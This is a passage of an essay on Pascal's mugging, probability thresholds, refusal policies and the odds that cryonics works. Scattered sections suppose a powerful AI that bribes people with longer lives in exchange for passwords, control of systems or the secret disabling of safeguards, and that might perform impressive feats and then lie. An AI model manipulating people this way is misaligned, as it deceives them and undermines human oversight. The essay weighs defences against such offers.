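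How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number γ (gamma). At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling, and society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is above 1, the utility of each year's consumption has a ceiling. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all at either value of γ.

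Jones's fuller model lets AI lengthen lives as well. It assumes a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI may halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, both for 10% growth and for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

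| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, the acceptable risk of extinction is only about two percentage points higher with infinite wealth than with 10% growth, because people who are already rich have little to gain from more consumption. Doubling their lifespan raises it by 24 points, because it gives them more years to enjoy without pushing them closer to the ceiling on a single year's utility. Jones describes these gains as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people live.

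In this model, only discounting the future limits the value of a long life, and the table uses an effective discount rate of 1% a year. Even at that rate, setting the death rate to zero in Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of just over 50% for γ = 2 or 3, about the same as in Caplan's coin flip. When Jones discounts the future less, halving the death rate is enough to justify a risk of about 90% in the singularity case. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence also finds that high risks are worth taking when people alive today could gain much longer lives.

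Jones does not treat the cut-offs as recommendations. His model counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. A ceiling on the value of a long life would also lower it, but perhaps not by much. In his simplest example, with no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of up to 50%. Valuing each life with the curve that has a ceiling of 1,000 undiminished years lowers that figure only to about 47%.

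## The case for ignoring very small chances

Someone can think there is a tiny chance that the mugger is honest, value every extra year of life equally and still keep their wallet, provided they don't multiply the chance by the number of years. The simplest way to avoid multiplying them is to treat a small enough chance as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg game in 1713 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested this in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas quote the letter in which he wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

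His rule gives the game a sensible price. If the prize starts at $2, each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected value. A player who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 counts only the first 13 lengths and values the game at about $13.

### Where to put the threshold

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) lists the thresholds that Bernoulli's followers have proposed for ignoring small chances. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought would worry nobody. In 2019 Bradley Monton put his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row. He argues that people ought to ignore chances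 below their threshold, but that each person may set their own, within reason.

Nicholas Smith (2014) makes a weaker claim, that people may ignore very small chances but need not. He wanted to give a definite value to the Pasadena game, which is related to the St. Petersburg game and has an undefined expected value. In a gamble with finitely many outcomes, his threshold for ignoring a chance can be lower than every chance involved. The mugger's offer is such a gamble, so Smith's view may not help Pascal at all.

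Monton's threshold lets Pascal ignore the mugger's offer, but only because Pascal also doubts that a wizard would keep his word. Pascal's credence in the mugger's powers alone, 1 in a quadrillion, would be too large to ignore. Someone who gives an AI a one-in-a-million chance of delivering a longer life could ignore its offer under Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's, but not under Monton's.

High thresholds are dangerous when risks repeat. A person who follows Buffon can ignore a daily 1-in-20,000 risk of death, but over 20,000 days, or about 55 years, that risk has a 63% chance of killing them. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs has raised an objection about repeated choices, and Smith and Monton reply that people should judge similar choices together. That is sensible, but it also helps muggers. If ten strangers each offer Pascal a separate 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of an enormous life, the offers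 together give him a chance of about 1 in a quadrillion. Pascal should then refuse any one of them alone but pay all ten strangers.

Small chances can also add up across people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid strikes, even though firing all the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. Similarly, if an AI asked many people for small favours, each person might ignore a tiny chance of contributing to a disaster that the favours together made likely.

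### Ten years in pieces

A rule that ignores improbable outcomes needs a way to decide what counts as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas consider a case in which the devil offers ten years of happy life with probability 1/2. If the ten years count as a single outcome, its probability is far above any plausible threshold. But fifty-one yes-or-no questions about how the decade goes, each as open as a coin toss, divide it into more than 2 quadrillion versions, each with a probability below Monton's threshold. Someone who ignores them all should be indifferent to the devil's offer, which is plainly wrong.

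Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other. That removes many irrelevant distinctions, but people can care about small differences in how long they live. Suppose a patient will live for between zero and ten more years, with every length equally likely, and always prefers an extra hour. Ten years contain about 88,000 hours, so the chance of dying in any particular hour is well below 1 in 10,000, and Buffon's rule ignores the patient's whole future. If the patient cares about every instant, each exact length has probability zero, and no threshold is low enough to avoid the problem.

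The rule can also lead a person to choose the worse of two gambles. Kosonen's example uses dollars but works equally well with years of life. In it, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the person ignores any outcome with a chance below 3%.

| Number drawn | Ticket A | Ticket B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 50 | 10 years | 100 years |
| 51 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 52–100 | nothing | nothing |

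Ticket B is never worse than A, and it gives 90 more years if the number is 50. But the chance of 100 years is only 1% with A and 2% with B, so the person ignores that outcome on both tickets. Of the 99 numbers left for A, 50 give ten years, for an average of 5.05 years. Of the 98 left for B, 49 give ten years, for an average of 5 years, so the person chooses A.

### Ignoring only the extremes

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with what they call tail discounting, which ignores only outcomes that are unusually good or bad for the gamble in question. An outcome belongs to the upper tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and to the lower tail if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. The person compares gambles by the expected value of their remaining outcomes, and considers the tails only to break a tie.

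Dividing a decade into versions now makes no difference, because the chance of getting one at least as good as a middling version stays large however many there are. The rule also chooses correctly between the two tickets. Each gives a 51% chance of at least ten years, so they tie, and the rule then picks B for its larger chance of 100 years. The mugger's quadrillions of days lie far out in the upper tail, which the rule ignores, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

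However, this protection depends on what else Pascal expects. Kosonen notes that if Pascal already has a fair chance of something at least as good as the mugger's prize, such as heaven, the prize is no longer in the tail. Any addition to its probability then counts in full, and Pascal should pay. Someone who thinks future medicine gives them a 1% chance of living for quadrillions of years would have no protection either. A variant that measures gains against what Pascal already expects would protect him again, but it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance, the principle Wilkinson used against timid people.

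Tail discounting also does nothing about long shots just above the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that the threshold is 0.00001. If the value of extra life has no upper limit, a 0.000011 chance of a long enough life is still better than a guaranteed life of any finite length, and that gamble is hardly less objectionable than one at 0.00001. Even Monton's much lower threshold would only delay the mugger. Pascal's odds are a fifth of that threshold, so if the mugger performed a conjuring trick that a wizard would be ten times as likely as a thief to perform, the odds would rise above it, and he could then win by naming a large enough number.

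Near the threshold, tiny differences in probability matter more than any difference in the prize. A chance of 10⁸⁰ years that falls just below the threshold is never better than a chance of one year that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a trillionth of a percent. A vague threshold might make this less arbitrary. Another option is to shrink the chances just above the threshold without reducing them to zero, but Kosonen observes that a bigger prize can make up for the reduction.

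### A die with twenty sides

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a game for exploiting a friend who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. You roll a twenty-sided die. On 1 to 19 you pay the friend a penny, and on 20 the friend pays you "one bazillion dollars". The friend ignores the chance of a 20, expects only to gain pennies and agrees to play. In the essay, the friend loses everything on the fifth roll. The chance of at least one 20 is only 23% after five rolls, but it passes 50% after 14.

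The friend could avoid this by judging the rolls together, since twenty of them carry a 64% risk of ruin, but that gives no reason to refuse a single roll.

The essay extends the game to a threshold of 1/n by using a die with more sides. But for Monton's threshold, the die would need about 2 quadrillion sides. At one roll a second, the exploiter would wait about 63 million years on average to win, and would pay out about $20 trillion in pennies first. So the game is a practical threat only to people with high thresholds, although anyone with a threshold would risk everything for a penny if the chance of losing were low enough.

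### Paying to lose a choice

Kosonen's main objection uses a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. The exploiter doesn't have to wait or be lucky. Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments. The axiom at issue here is Independence, which requires someone who prefers X to Y to prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, whatever they would get otherwise. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* explains that Independence is the axiom that forces preferences to be linear in probabilities, and calls the others relatively uncontroversial.

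Suppose a woman ignores chances of 1% or less. She would rather have nothing than toss a coin to win $1 or lose $1,000,000. Now suppose that, whichever option she picks, she has a 98% chance of receiving $1 instead and only a 2% chance of getting the option she picked.

| | 1% | 1% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, mixed | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Coin toss, mixed | lose $1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

The chance of losing the million is now small enough to ignore, so she prefers the second row, where a dollar seems more likely. Her preference has reversed, which violates Independence, and it would reverse however large the loss was.

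An exploiter can profit from the reversal. The woman starts with the mixed coin toss. The exploiter tells her that if the 2% case arises, she may swap the toss for a payoff of zero. She knows she would accept, because her chance of losing a million would then be one half. Her gamble with the right to swap therefore amounts to the first row, which she likes less. So she pays a fraction of a cent to remove that right, though she could have kept the original gamble for free by declining the swap.

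One escape is to make a plan and stick to it. The woman could resolve never to swap, but then she might have to accept a coin toss that would either win her a dollar or lose her a million, when she could refuse and lose nothing. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends that.

She could instead ignore her future choices and take whatever looks best at each step. But a seller can then split a very unlikely bet into stages. In Kosonen's example, someone whose threshold is just below 1% takes a 1% chance of $10, then stakes the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, and so on. Eight such stages have a combined chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the same as the mugger's offer. A person who looks ahead would refuse the first stage, but looking ahead also led the woman to pay to have the swap removed.

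Replacing the threshold with knowledge leads to the same trouble. Pascal might say he knows the mugger will not deliver, and ignore any possibility he knows to be false. Kosonen compares two lottery tickets. One pays a modest prize for at least five correct numbers out of seven, and the other pays a great prize for all seven. The owner of the first ticket knows that the second would lose. But after getting five numbers right, they would no longer know this and would swap their winnings for the second ticket. Because they foresee the swap, they would pay now to prevent anyone from offering it.

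In the journal article *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) again argues against discounting small chances. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of ignoring small chances, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the reckless ones or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the situation does not help.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the objections to rejecting long shots affect only the less plausible versions of that view, and that reckless people face the remaining problems too. The second point is a fair reply to someone with unbounded utility, since Kosonen grants that such a person is also open to money pumps in cases with infinitely many outcomes. It is a weaker reply to someone with bounded utility, who can turn down the mugger and still satisfy all the standard axioms.

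### Why caution about risk is not enough

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility also gives up Independence, but it has no threshold. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose a coin toss gives a woman 10 more years of life or 20. The expected value is 15 years. If her r squares every probability, she values the toss at 10 years plus a quarter of the other 10, or 12.5 years.

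For a long shot this again gives r(p) × u(N), which has no limit if u has none, and even extreme caution would not stop the mugger. Consider the function

r(p) = e^(1 − 1/p)

A discount steep enough to cut a 10% chance to about 1 in 8,000 would make a person absurdly timid in everyday life. The same discount cuts the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion chance to a decimal point followed by about 4 quadrillion zeros. A promise of a googolplex days of life still easily outweighs it, because a googolplex has a googol zeros.

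Only a weighting function that gives small chances zero or infinitesimal weight can stop the mugger. Buchak's formal theory rules out zero weight for positive chances, though she allows it in some discussions. Beckstead and Thomas show that infinitesimal weights turn the theory into a form of tail discounting, which has the same difficulty with chances just above the threshold.

### When only dominance is binding

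In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes that rationality requires only that a person follow stochastic dominance. Under this rule, a person must avoid an option only if another has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

Taken alone, this seems to require too little. It allows someone to refuse a coin toss that would save a million lives on heads and kill one person on tails, since the toss might turn out worse than doing nothing. Tarsney's solution is to take into account the person's uncertainty about everything else. He compares this person to a young woman choosing a retirement fund, who cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on the unknown value of her other assets. Likewise, someone who cares about the total value in the world is very unsure what it will be, whatever they do. Tarsney calls this background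 uncertainty, and proves that enough of it makes an option with a higher expected value stochastically dominant.

Suppose the number of good lives the world will contain anyway is uncertain, and the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1,000 lives above or below the most likely number. A coin toss that would either save 11 lives or lose 10 then gives a better chance than doing nothing of reaching any given total. Anyone who wants more good lives therefore has to accept the toss, however much they dislike risk.

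Long shots, such as giving up one life for a small chance of saving a vast number, are different. Giving up the life makes someone miss a given total if they would otherwise have reached it exactly. Winning helps them reach that total only if they would otherwise have missed it. In the lower tail of this example, exactly reaching a total is about a thousandth as likely as missing it. So the long shot can be compulsory only if the chance of winning is at least about 1 in 1,000, no matter how many lives the prize would save.

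The cut-off here is roughly the size of the sacrifice divided by the spread of the background uncertainty, so nobody has to choose it the way Buffon chose his. Tarsney spends part of the paper defending the idea that facts neither option affects can change what a person ought to do, which may seem odd. The cut-off may also be too low to help an altruist. The mugger asks for one happy day and offers odds of 1 in 10¹⁶, so giving up the day could be required of someone whose uncertainty spreads over more than 10¹⁶ days. That is about 340 billion lives of 80 years, and a person who wonders whether other galaxies are inhabited could easily be that unsure. Wilkinson's argument from the Indus Valley relies on uncertainty wide enough to have this effect.

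A person who cares only about their own life has far less background uncertainty. Suppose Pascal has up to 40 years left, or about 15,000 days, and is roughly as likely to die on one day as on any other. For him to be required to give up a day for a long shot, its odds would have to be better than 1 in 15,000 at the very least.

In fact the offer would need far better odds, because his remaining time cannot fall below zero. Giving up a day lowers his chance of having at least one more happy hour. Winning makes up for this only if he would otherwise have had less than an hour left, which is about 24 times less likely than having between one hour and 25. The chance of winning would have to be 96%, and higher still for a target of one minute.

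So the rule allows Pascal to refuse the mugger, but it also allows him to refuse to give up one day for an even chance of 10,000 years of life. It would give equally little guidance to a self-interested person deciding whether to help an AI, even if the AI were quite likely to deliver. The rule also doesn't forbid Pascal to pay, since handing over the wallet gives him a better chance of living a quadrillion days than keeping it does.

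## The case for refusing as a fixed policy

If rationality allows Pascal either to pay or to refuse, he could choose which to do before he meets a mugger. The offers people receive depend partly on how others expect them to respond. Bostrom's mugger switches from offering money to offering happy days only after mentioning that he has heard how Pascal makes decisions. If Pascal had been known for refusing such offers, the mugger would have had little reason to try the story about the Seventh Dimension.

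Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* compares the puzzle with ordinary robbery. Robbers carry guns because people hand over their money at gunpoint. If people also paid robbers who pointed bananas, robbers would switch to bananas. Likewise, paying strangers who claim to be wizards gives people a reason to make the claim.

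### Always paying and never paying

Suppose a thousand muggers will approach Pascal if he is known for paying, but only one if he is known for refusing. The extra 999 are all frauds. The one who would have come anyway has a 1-in-10¹⁶ chance of being genuine, as in Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal cannot tell them apart, and each asks for money worth one happy day.

| | Always pay | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
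| Muggers who approach Pascal | 1,000 | 1 |
| Happy days he gives up | 1,000 | 0 |
| Expected days gained if each promises 10¹⁸ | 100 | 0 |
| Net result | −900 | 0 |
| Expected days gained if each promises 10²⁰ | 10,000 | 0 |
| Net result | +9,000 | 0 |

The original offer of 10¹⁸ days was worth an average of 99 days to Pascal when judged alone, but a policy of paying for such offers loses him 900 days.

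Pascal could discover part of this without thinking about policies. If he knows that he attracts frauds, he should give each of the thousand muggers only a 1-in-10¹⁹ chance of being genuine, which makes an offer of 10¹⁸ days worth a tenth of a day in expectation. So he starts refusing. But once people learn that he refuses, the frauds stop coming, the next mugger is more likely to be genuine, and paying looks worthwhile again, so he has no stable answer as long as he decides case by case.

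The simplest remedy is to commit to refusing in advance. Pascal could leave his wallet at home, or give it to a friend with instructions to ignore his pleas. Expected utility theory permits this if it deters enough frauds. Decision theories differ on what someone should do if he has made no such arrangement and now faces a mugger, because refusing can't undo the mugger's decision to come.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, and follows it even when it would now gain by breaking it. Pascal then refuses because a policy of refusing deters muggers, whether or not this particular refusal does.

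This way of choosing sometimes favours paying. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays the $100 even after seeing tails. Whether Pascal should adopt a policy of paying depends on the same kind of calculation.

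Many philosophers reject this reasoning. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discusses a related theory and a game with two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and a demon has put a million dollars in the second if she predicted that the player would take only that box. Schwarz argues that taking both boxes is rational because it brings $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever the demon predicted, even though most people who take both leave with only $1,000 and most who take one leave with a million. By the same argument, Pascal may benefit from being someone who refuses, even if refusing this mugger is a mistake. The disagreement matters less if Pascal expects more muggers, because refusing this one publicly helps to discourage the next.

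### When the promise outgrows the losses

The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. If the muggers promise a hundred times as much, always paying becomes the better policy again. More frauds only increase Pascal's losses, which can never exceed everything he has. If he has 15,000 days left to live, he would do better to risk them all for a 1-in-10¹⁶ chance of more than 1.5 × 10²⁰ days.

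A commenter under Mowshowitz's post objects that the reasons for not being an easy target all concern ordinary losses, and that without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance of a googolplex outweighs them. Another commenter adds that someone who really valued the promise so highly would keep paying one fraud after another, then look desperately for more money to give them.

Mowshowitz replies that before anyone approaches him, he considers genuine muggers who offer no evidence so improbable that they barely affect his choice of policy. When someone makes the claim, he raises the probability enormously but keeps the policy, and he accepts that this is inconsistent. He also argues that refusing has vast stakes too, because similar people in other worlds, including those the mugger offers to save, face linked decisions. The first reply depends on that initial probability being very low, and the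 second weighs one speculative benefit against another without giving much reason to think that the benefit of refusing is larger.

His most useful suggestion is to disregard the size of a number when the only evidence for it is someone's word. A charity that can show by calculation that it would save 20,000 birds deserves more interest than one that would save 2,000. But if a stranger merely states the numbers, 3^^^^3 should move the listener no more than 3^^^3. In effect this sets a = 1 in the formula for falling credence, so a bigger promise is worth no more than a smaller one. This supports the policy of refusing, but it does so by limiting p.

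Someone with unbounded utility has one reason for refusing that grows with the stakes. If Pascal gives his wallet to the first mugger, he has nothing left for a later mugger with better evidence. But this reason supports waiting for a better long shot rather than refusing every time, and the first mugger can counter it by promising more.

A ceiling on u also supports the policy, though the ceiling alone does not justify refusing every offer. If the value of extra life is capped at 1,000 undiminished years, a 1-in-1,000 chance of endless life is worth one year, which would justify a favour that takes 100 days. But if doing such favours attracts ten frauds who each ask for another 100 days, the favours take 1,100 days in total, and it is better to refuse them all.

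It is uncertain how many frauds a payer would attract. One commenter doubts that anyone would bother to find a known payer for five dollars. Mowshowitz thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that somebody would try the trick on him within a year, just for fun. The commenter's doubt depends on the effort of approaching people, so it applies less to an AI that can send the same offer to millions of people.

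### Szabo and the quality of the evidence

A policy of refusal must specify which offers it covers. In *Pascal's Scams* (2012), an essay that *Probability* (2013) reprints in part, the computer scientist Nick Szabo proposes refusing a whole class of claims, those of movements and belief systems that rely on very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. In his view, a low probability estimate in such a case usually reflects evidence too poor to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from a chance of 1 in a billion, rather than known odds like those of a lottery.

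For someone who values every dollar equally, a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion is worth up to $1 million, while a 1-in-a-billion chance is worth up to $1. Szabo adds that when evidence is poor, a little more of it can change an estimate by a large factor. He first says the estimate is as likely to rise as to fall, then says that human imagination and bias make a fall more likely.

Poor evidence about the odds doesn't make a gamble bad by itself. Someone who thinks 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion are equally likely to be right should act on their average, about 1 in 2,000, and could still spend half a million dollars. For an estimate to be consistent, a thousandfold fall has to be a thousand times as likely as a thousandfold rise. Poor evidence is a reason to refuse only because it makes it easy for people to start with a figure that is far too high, especially when the person who suggested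 the figure wants their money.

Szabo explained his criteria further in *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay. Protection against asteroids passes his tests, even though a large impact is very improbable, while a stranger's promise of quadrillions of days fails all of them. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact from orbits, engineers can simulate and test ways to deflect an asteroid, and more observation makes the estimated odds more accurate. Another participant said a search that had found over 90% of the largest asteroids had cost roughly $100 million.

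Critics in the same discussion replied that having these features does not show that a claim deserves to be ignored. One of them had no good theory of such wagers, so he divided his resources among studying the problem, backing the most promising long shot and attending to ordinary priorities. Another participant applied Szabo's label to mind uploading, a proposed way of extending life by copying a brain into a computer, arguing that people who preserve brains for a living see no practical way to do it. That is a reason to assign uploading a low probability today, but a single experiment could change the estimate.

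Szabo's main target was the belief that general AI would transform the world. He expected specialised programs to remain far better than general ones. General-purpose language models have since overtaken specialised programs at translation, coding and many other tasks, so the class of claims he wanted people to dismiss included at least one worth taking seriously.

In 1939, Enrico Fermi told Leo Szilard and Isidor Rabi that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. A habit of dismissing speculative weapons would have been disastrous here. But ten per cent is far higher than the mugger's odds, and the idea passed Szabo's third test, because physicists could find out whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons, and soon did.

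Other writers defend acting on small chances that rest on good evidence. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that airline pilots train for emergencies that most of them will never meet, and few people think of this as a Pascal's mugging. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes a similar point about shared efforts. Any one person has little chance of preventing a catastrophe from AI, but that doesn't mean nobody should try. A sensible policy of refusal therefore has to depend on the evidence for a claim and the chance of improving that evidence, and cannot exclude everything improbable.

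### Rules for the alley

The most natural rule is to demand part of the reward first. Bostrom's mugger says he can give Pascal any finite sum of money that night, so Pascal could ask for 20 livres before handing over his 10, and an ordinary thief would leave. But fraudsters sometimes pay small early instalments to win larger sums, and honest sellers cannot always deliver in advance. Cryonics organisations, which freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them, cannot revive anyone first. They insist on payment in advance because earlier failures left preserved patients abandoned or thawed.

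An offerer with real powers can easily pass this test. If an AI cures the helper's arthritis as a first instalment, it demonstrates its powers, but the helper still has to guess how it will act once it has received the favour. The helper can limit the loss at each stage by granting the favour in equally small steps. This works for computing time but not for a password, because a password is either secret or not.

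Requiring proof that the listener can check has a similar limit. Mowshowitz at first refuses the mugger in *Pascal's Muggle*, but pays once the sky opens. Someone who can tear a hole in the sky has easier ways to get five dollars than lying. Paying only after such a display also doesn't encourage ordinary frauds.

This argument works well when the offerer asks for five dollars, but it fails if the offerer wants something that only the listener can provide. An AI that needs a particular engineer's password has a strong reason to perform an impressive feat and then lie. The feat is evidence that the AI is more able to keep its promise, but also that it is more dangerous if it doesn't. No demonstration today can confirm a lifespan of a million years, although doctors could check over time whether a treatment had slowed ageing.

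A policy of refusing anything irreversible is much harder to undermine with impressive feats, because the listener doesn't have to judge the offerer. Under this rule, an engineer might run a harmless calculation for an AI but would never give it control of a system if nobody could take that control back. The rule has a serious drawback for someone with a month to live, however, because their refusal would also be irreversible.

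Consulting others gives some protection even against a powerful offerer, since people it has promised nothing can judge the deal more calmly. The protection is incomplete because the offerer could make promises to them too. Consultation also takes time, and a demand for haste or secrecy is a warning sign. Bostrom's mugger, for example, hurries his target by calling his offer final and saying he must leave for an appointment in the Seventh Dimension.

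### When the price is betrayal

Just before giving in, Bostrom's Pascal asks whether the deal is legitimate, since he is trying to be a good Christian. The mugger tells him to think of it as foreign trade, then answers the moral question by adding another benefit, the help the deal will bring to very many orphans.

Accepting a moral constraint is the only defence that works even if the mugger's arithmetic is entirely correct. A constraint forbids certain acts, such as betraying people who trust you, even when the act would have better results. If an AI offers an engineer a million years of life for secretly disabling the safeguards that protect other people, the engineer can refuse without estimating the probability p or the utility u(N). Even if the extra life were certain and endless, the act would still be a betrayal for personal gain.

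A moral constraint against betraying or harming others covers only some offers. Giving away one's own wallet betrays nobody, so Pascal's original problem remains. Many people who accept constraints also allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and a mugger can try to qualify for an exception by promising benefits to others, such as the orphans. Most favours a mugger might ask for also carry only a risk of harming someone. A constraint against every such risk would forbid driving a car, while one that ignores small risks needs a threshold, which brings its own problems.

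A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, replies that a constraint can require people to let something much worse happen, and that harm to others belongs in c with every other loss. But if utility is unbounded, a long enough life promised to one person would then outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth. Eight billion people with an average of 40 years left have about 3 × 10¹¹ years between them, so at odds of 1 in 10¹⁶, the promise would have to exceed about 3 × 10²⁷ years.

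Consequentialists who cap the value of a life don't have to accept an offer just because it promises enough extra life. If extra life is worth at most 1,000 years at full value, a 1% chance of living forever is worth at most ten years, which cannot justify the death of one stranger with 40 years left. They can also support a firm rule against betrayal, because people judge badly when they stand to gain and because colleagues need to trust one another. A consequentialist with unbounded utility can adopt the same rule, but must break it if the promise is large enough.

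## Would a powerful AI's offer really be a long shot?

Most of the defences so far are responses to a mugger who has about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering. Bostrom invented that figure for a man who claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, and it need not apply to an AI. If an AI has a few percent chance of delivering a much longer life, its offer resembles risky surgery more than Pascal's mugging, and patients decide about surgery without first solving any puzzle about tiny probabilities.

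### Large payoffs and tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, complains that people dismiss arguments merely because they mention an enormous payoff. His main example is cryonics, or freezing the dead for later revival. When one person says that cryonics could add a thousand years of life if it works, another replies that this is a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky thinks the reply rests on a bad inference. The listener sees that the payoff is large enough for the argument to work even if the probability were tiny, then concludes that the probability is tiny and stops thinking about it.

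A large payoff isn't necessarily improbable. In Yudkowsky's view, Pascal's wager fails because any particular god is extremely improbable, and because other equally improbable gods might punish people for the same belief. Anyone who compares cryonics to the wager has to show that cryonics has these faults too.

One way to test an argument is to make the odds much worse and see whether its conclusion changes. Pascal's would stay the same, because his reward is infinite. By contrast, the economist David Friedman, in *Low Probability Gambles*, thinks membership in Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, is worth the price at a 10% chance of revival but not at 0.01%.

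Some defenders of cryonics argue as Pascal did, and the comparison with him is fair in their case. In *Pascal's Wager taken out of deep freeze*, Cook writes that the ethicist David Shaw defends a "Cryonic Wager" that needs only a "slim chance" of revival, since people who expect no afterlife have no other chance of living again.

### Multiplying out the odds of cryonics

Friedman lists what has to go right for him. He must die of something that leaves his brain intact, someone must recognise him as a member and call Alcor, and its staff must reach his body in time. Medicine must learn to revive him and cure whatever killed him. Alcor must survive until then, and someone must choose to revive him. He must also wake up in a world he prefers to being dead. He joined even though he cannot tell whether his overall chance is 10%, 1% or 0.01%.

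If each of these seven conditions had an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the overall chance would be 21%. At 50% each, it would be 0.8%. Friedman would have to give each condition only about a 1 in 190 chance to reach the mugger's odds. A few ordinary conditions can produce odds that low only if some of them are close to impossible.

Several people have published their own figures. The spreadsheet *Cryonics Probabilities* includes one chain by a LessWrong user called jimrandomh. It allows a 30% chance of an insurmountable technical obstacle, 5% that a ban prevents revival, 20% that society decides against reviving the person and 25% that civilization collapses or humanity dies out. The remaining risks are 15% for a failed or late freezing, 10% for a mistake by the cryonics company and 5% for the possibility that a person is more than their brain. Multiplying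 the chances of avoiding each one gives

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.29

In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Jeff Kaufman (2012) went through 23 possible causes of failure, plus "other", with five companions. Gwern has collected further estimates. Merkle, in *Will Cryonics Work?*, is more optimistic than any of them, but he assumes that preservation is good and that the technology for revival will arrive, and he sets aside dystopian futures.

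| Source of the estimate | Chance that cryonics works |
|---|---|
| Merkle, with his assumptions | 85% or more |
| Most optimistic of Kaufman's group | 65% |
| jimrandomh | 29% |
| LessWrong survey of 2012, average of 1,100 answers | 18% |
| Robin Hanson | about 6% |
| Kaufman himself | 1 in 1,500 |

The highest figure from the bus is almost a thousand times the lowest, which is Kaufman's. But even his figure is more than a trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger.

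Much of the disagreement on the bus was about whether current methods preserve enough of the brain. One of Kaufman's companions saw no risk of failure there, while Kaufman put it at 95%, largely because a neuroscientist had argued online that freezing destroys information at the connections between brain cells. Neuroscientists surveyed later were less pessimistic. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, and 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of those connections. McKenzie's essay *How likely is brain preservation to work?* reports that they gave a median estimate of 41% for the chance that the best-tested method keeps enough information to decode at least some memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

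The same three researchers asked 334 American doctors a similar question for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). The median answer was 25.5%. If Kaufman had used that figure instead of his own 5%, his overall odds would have improved from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 300. However, both surveys asked about preservation under ideal conditions. McKenzie, who works for an organisation that offers brain preservation, thinks the field's biggest problem is practical failures, such as a person dying alone and not being found for days.

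Multiplying the chances of each step can also give too low an answer. McKenzie points out that the steps depend on one another, since good evidence that preservation works would attract money, better organisations and more research on revival. Suppose there is a 41% chance that preservation works in principle. If it does, each of four later steps has a 70% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. The chance of revival is then 9.8%. Someone who multiplied 41% by the average chance of each later step, 40.5%, would get only 1.1%. Kaufman avoided this mistake by asking for the chance of each failure assuming every earlier step had succeeded.

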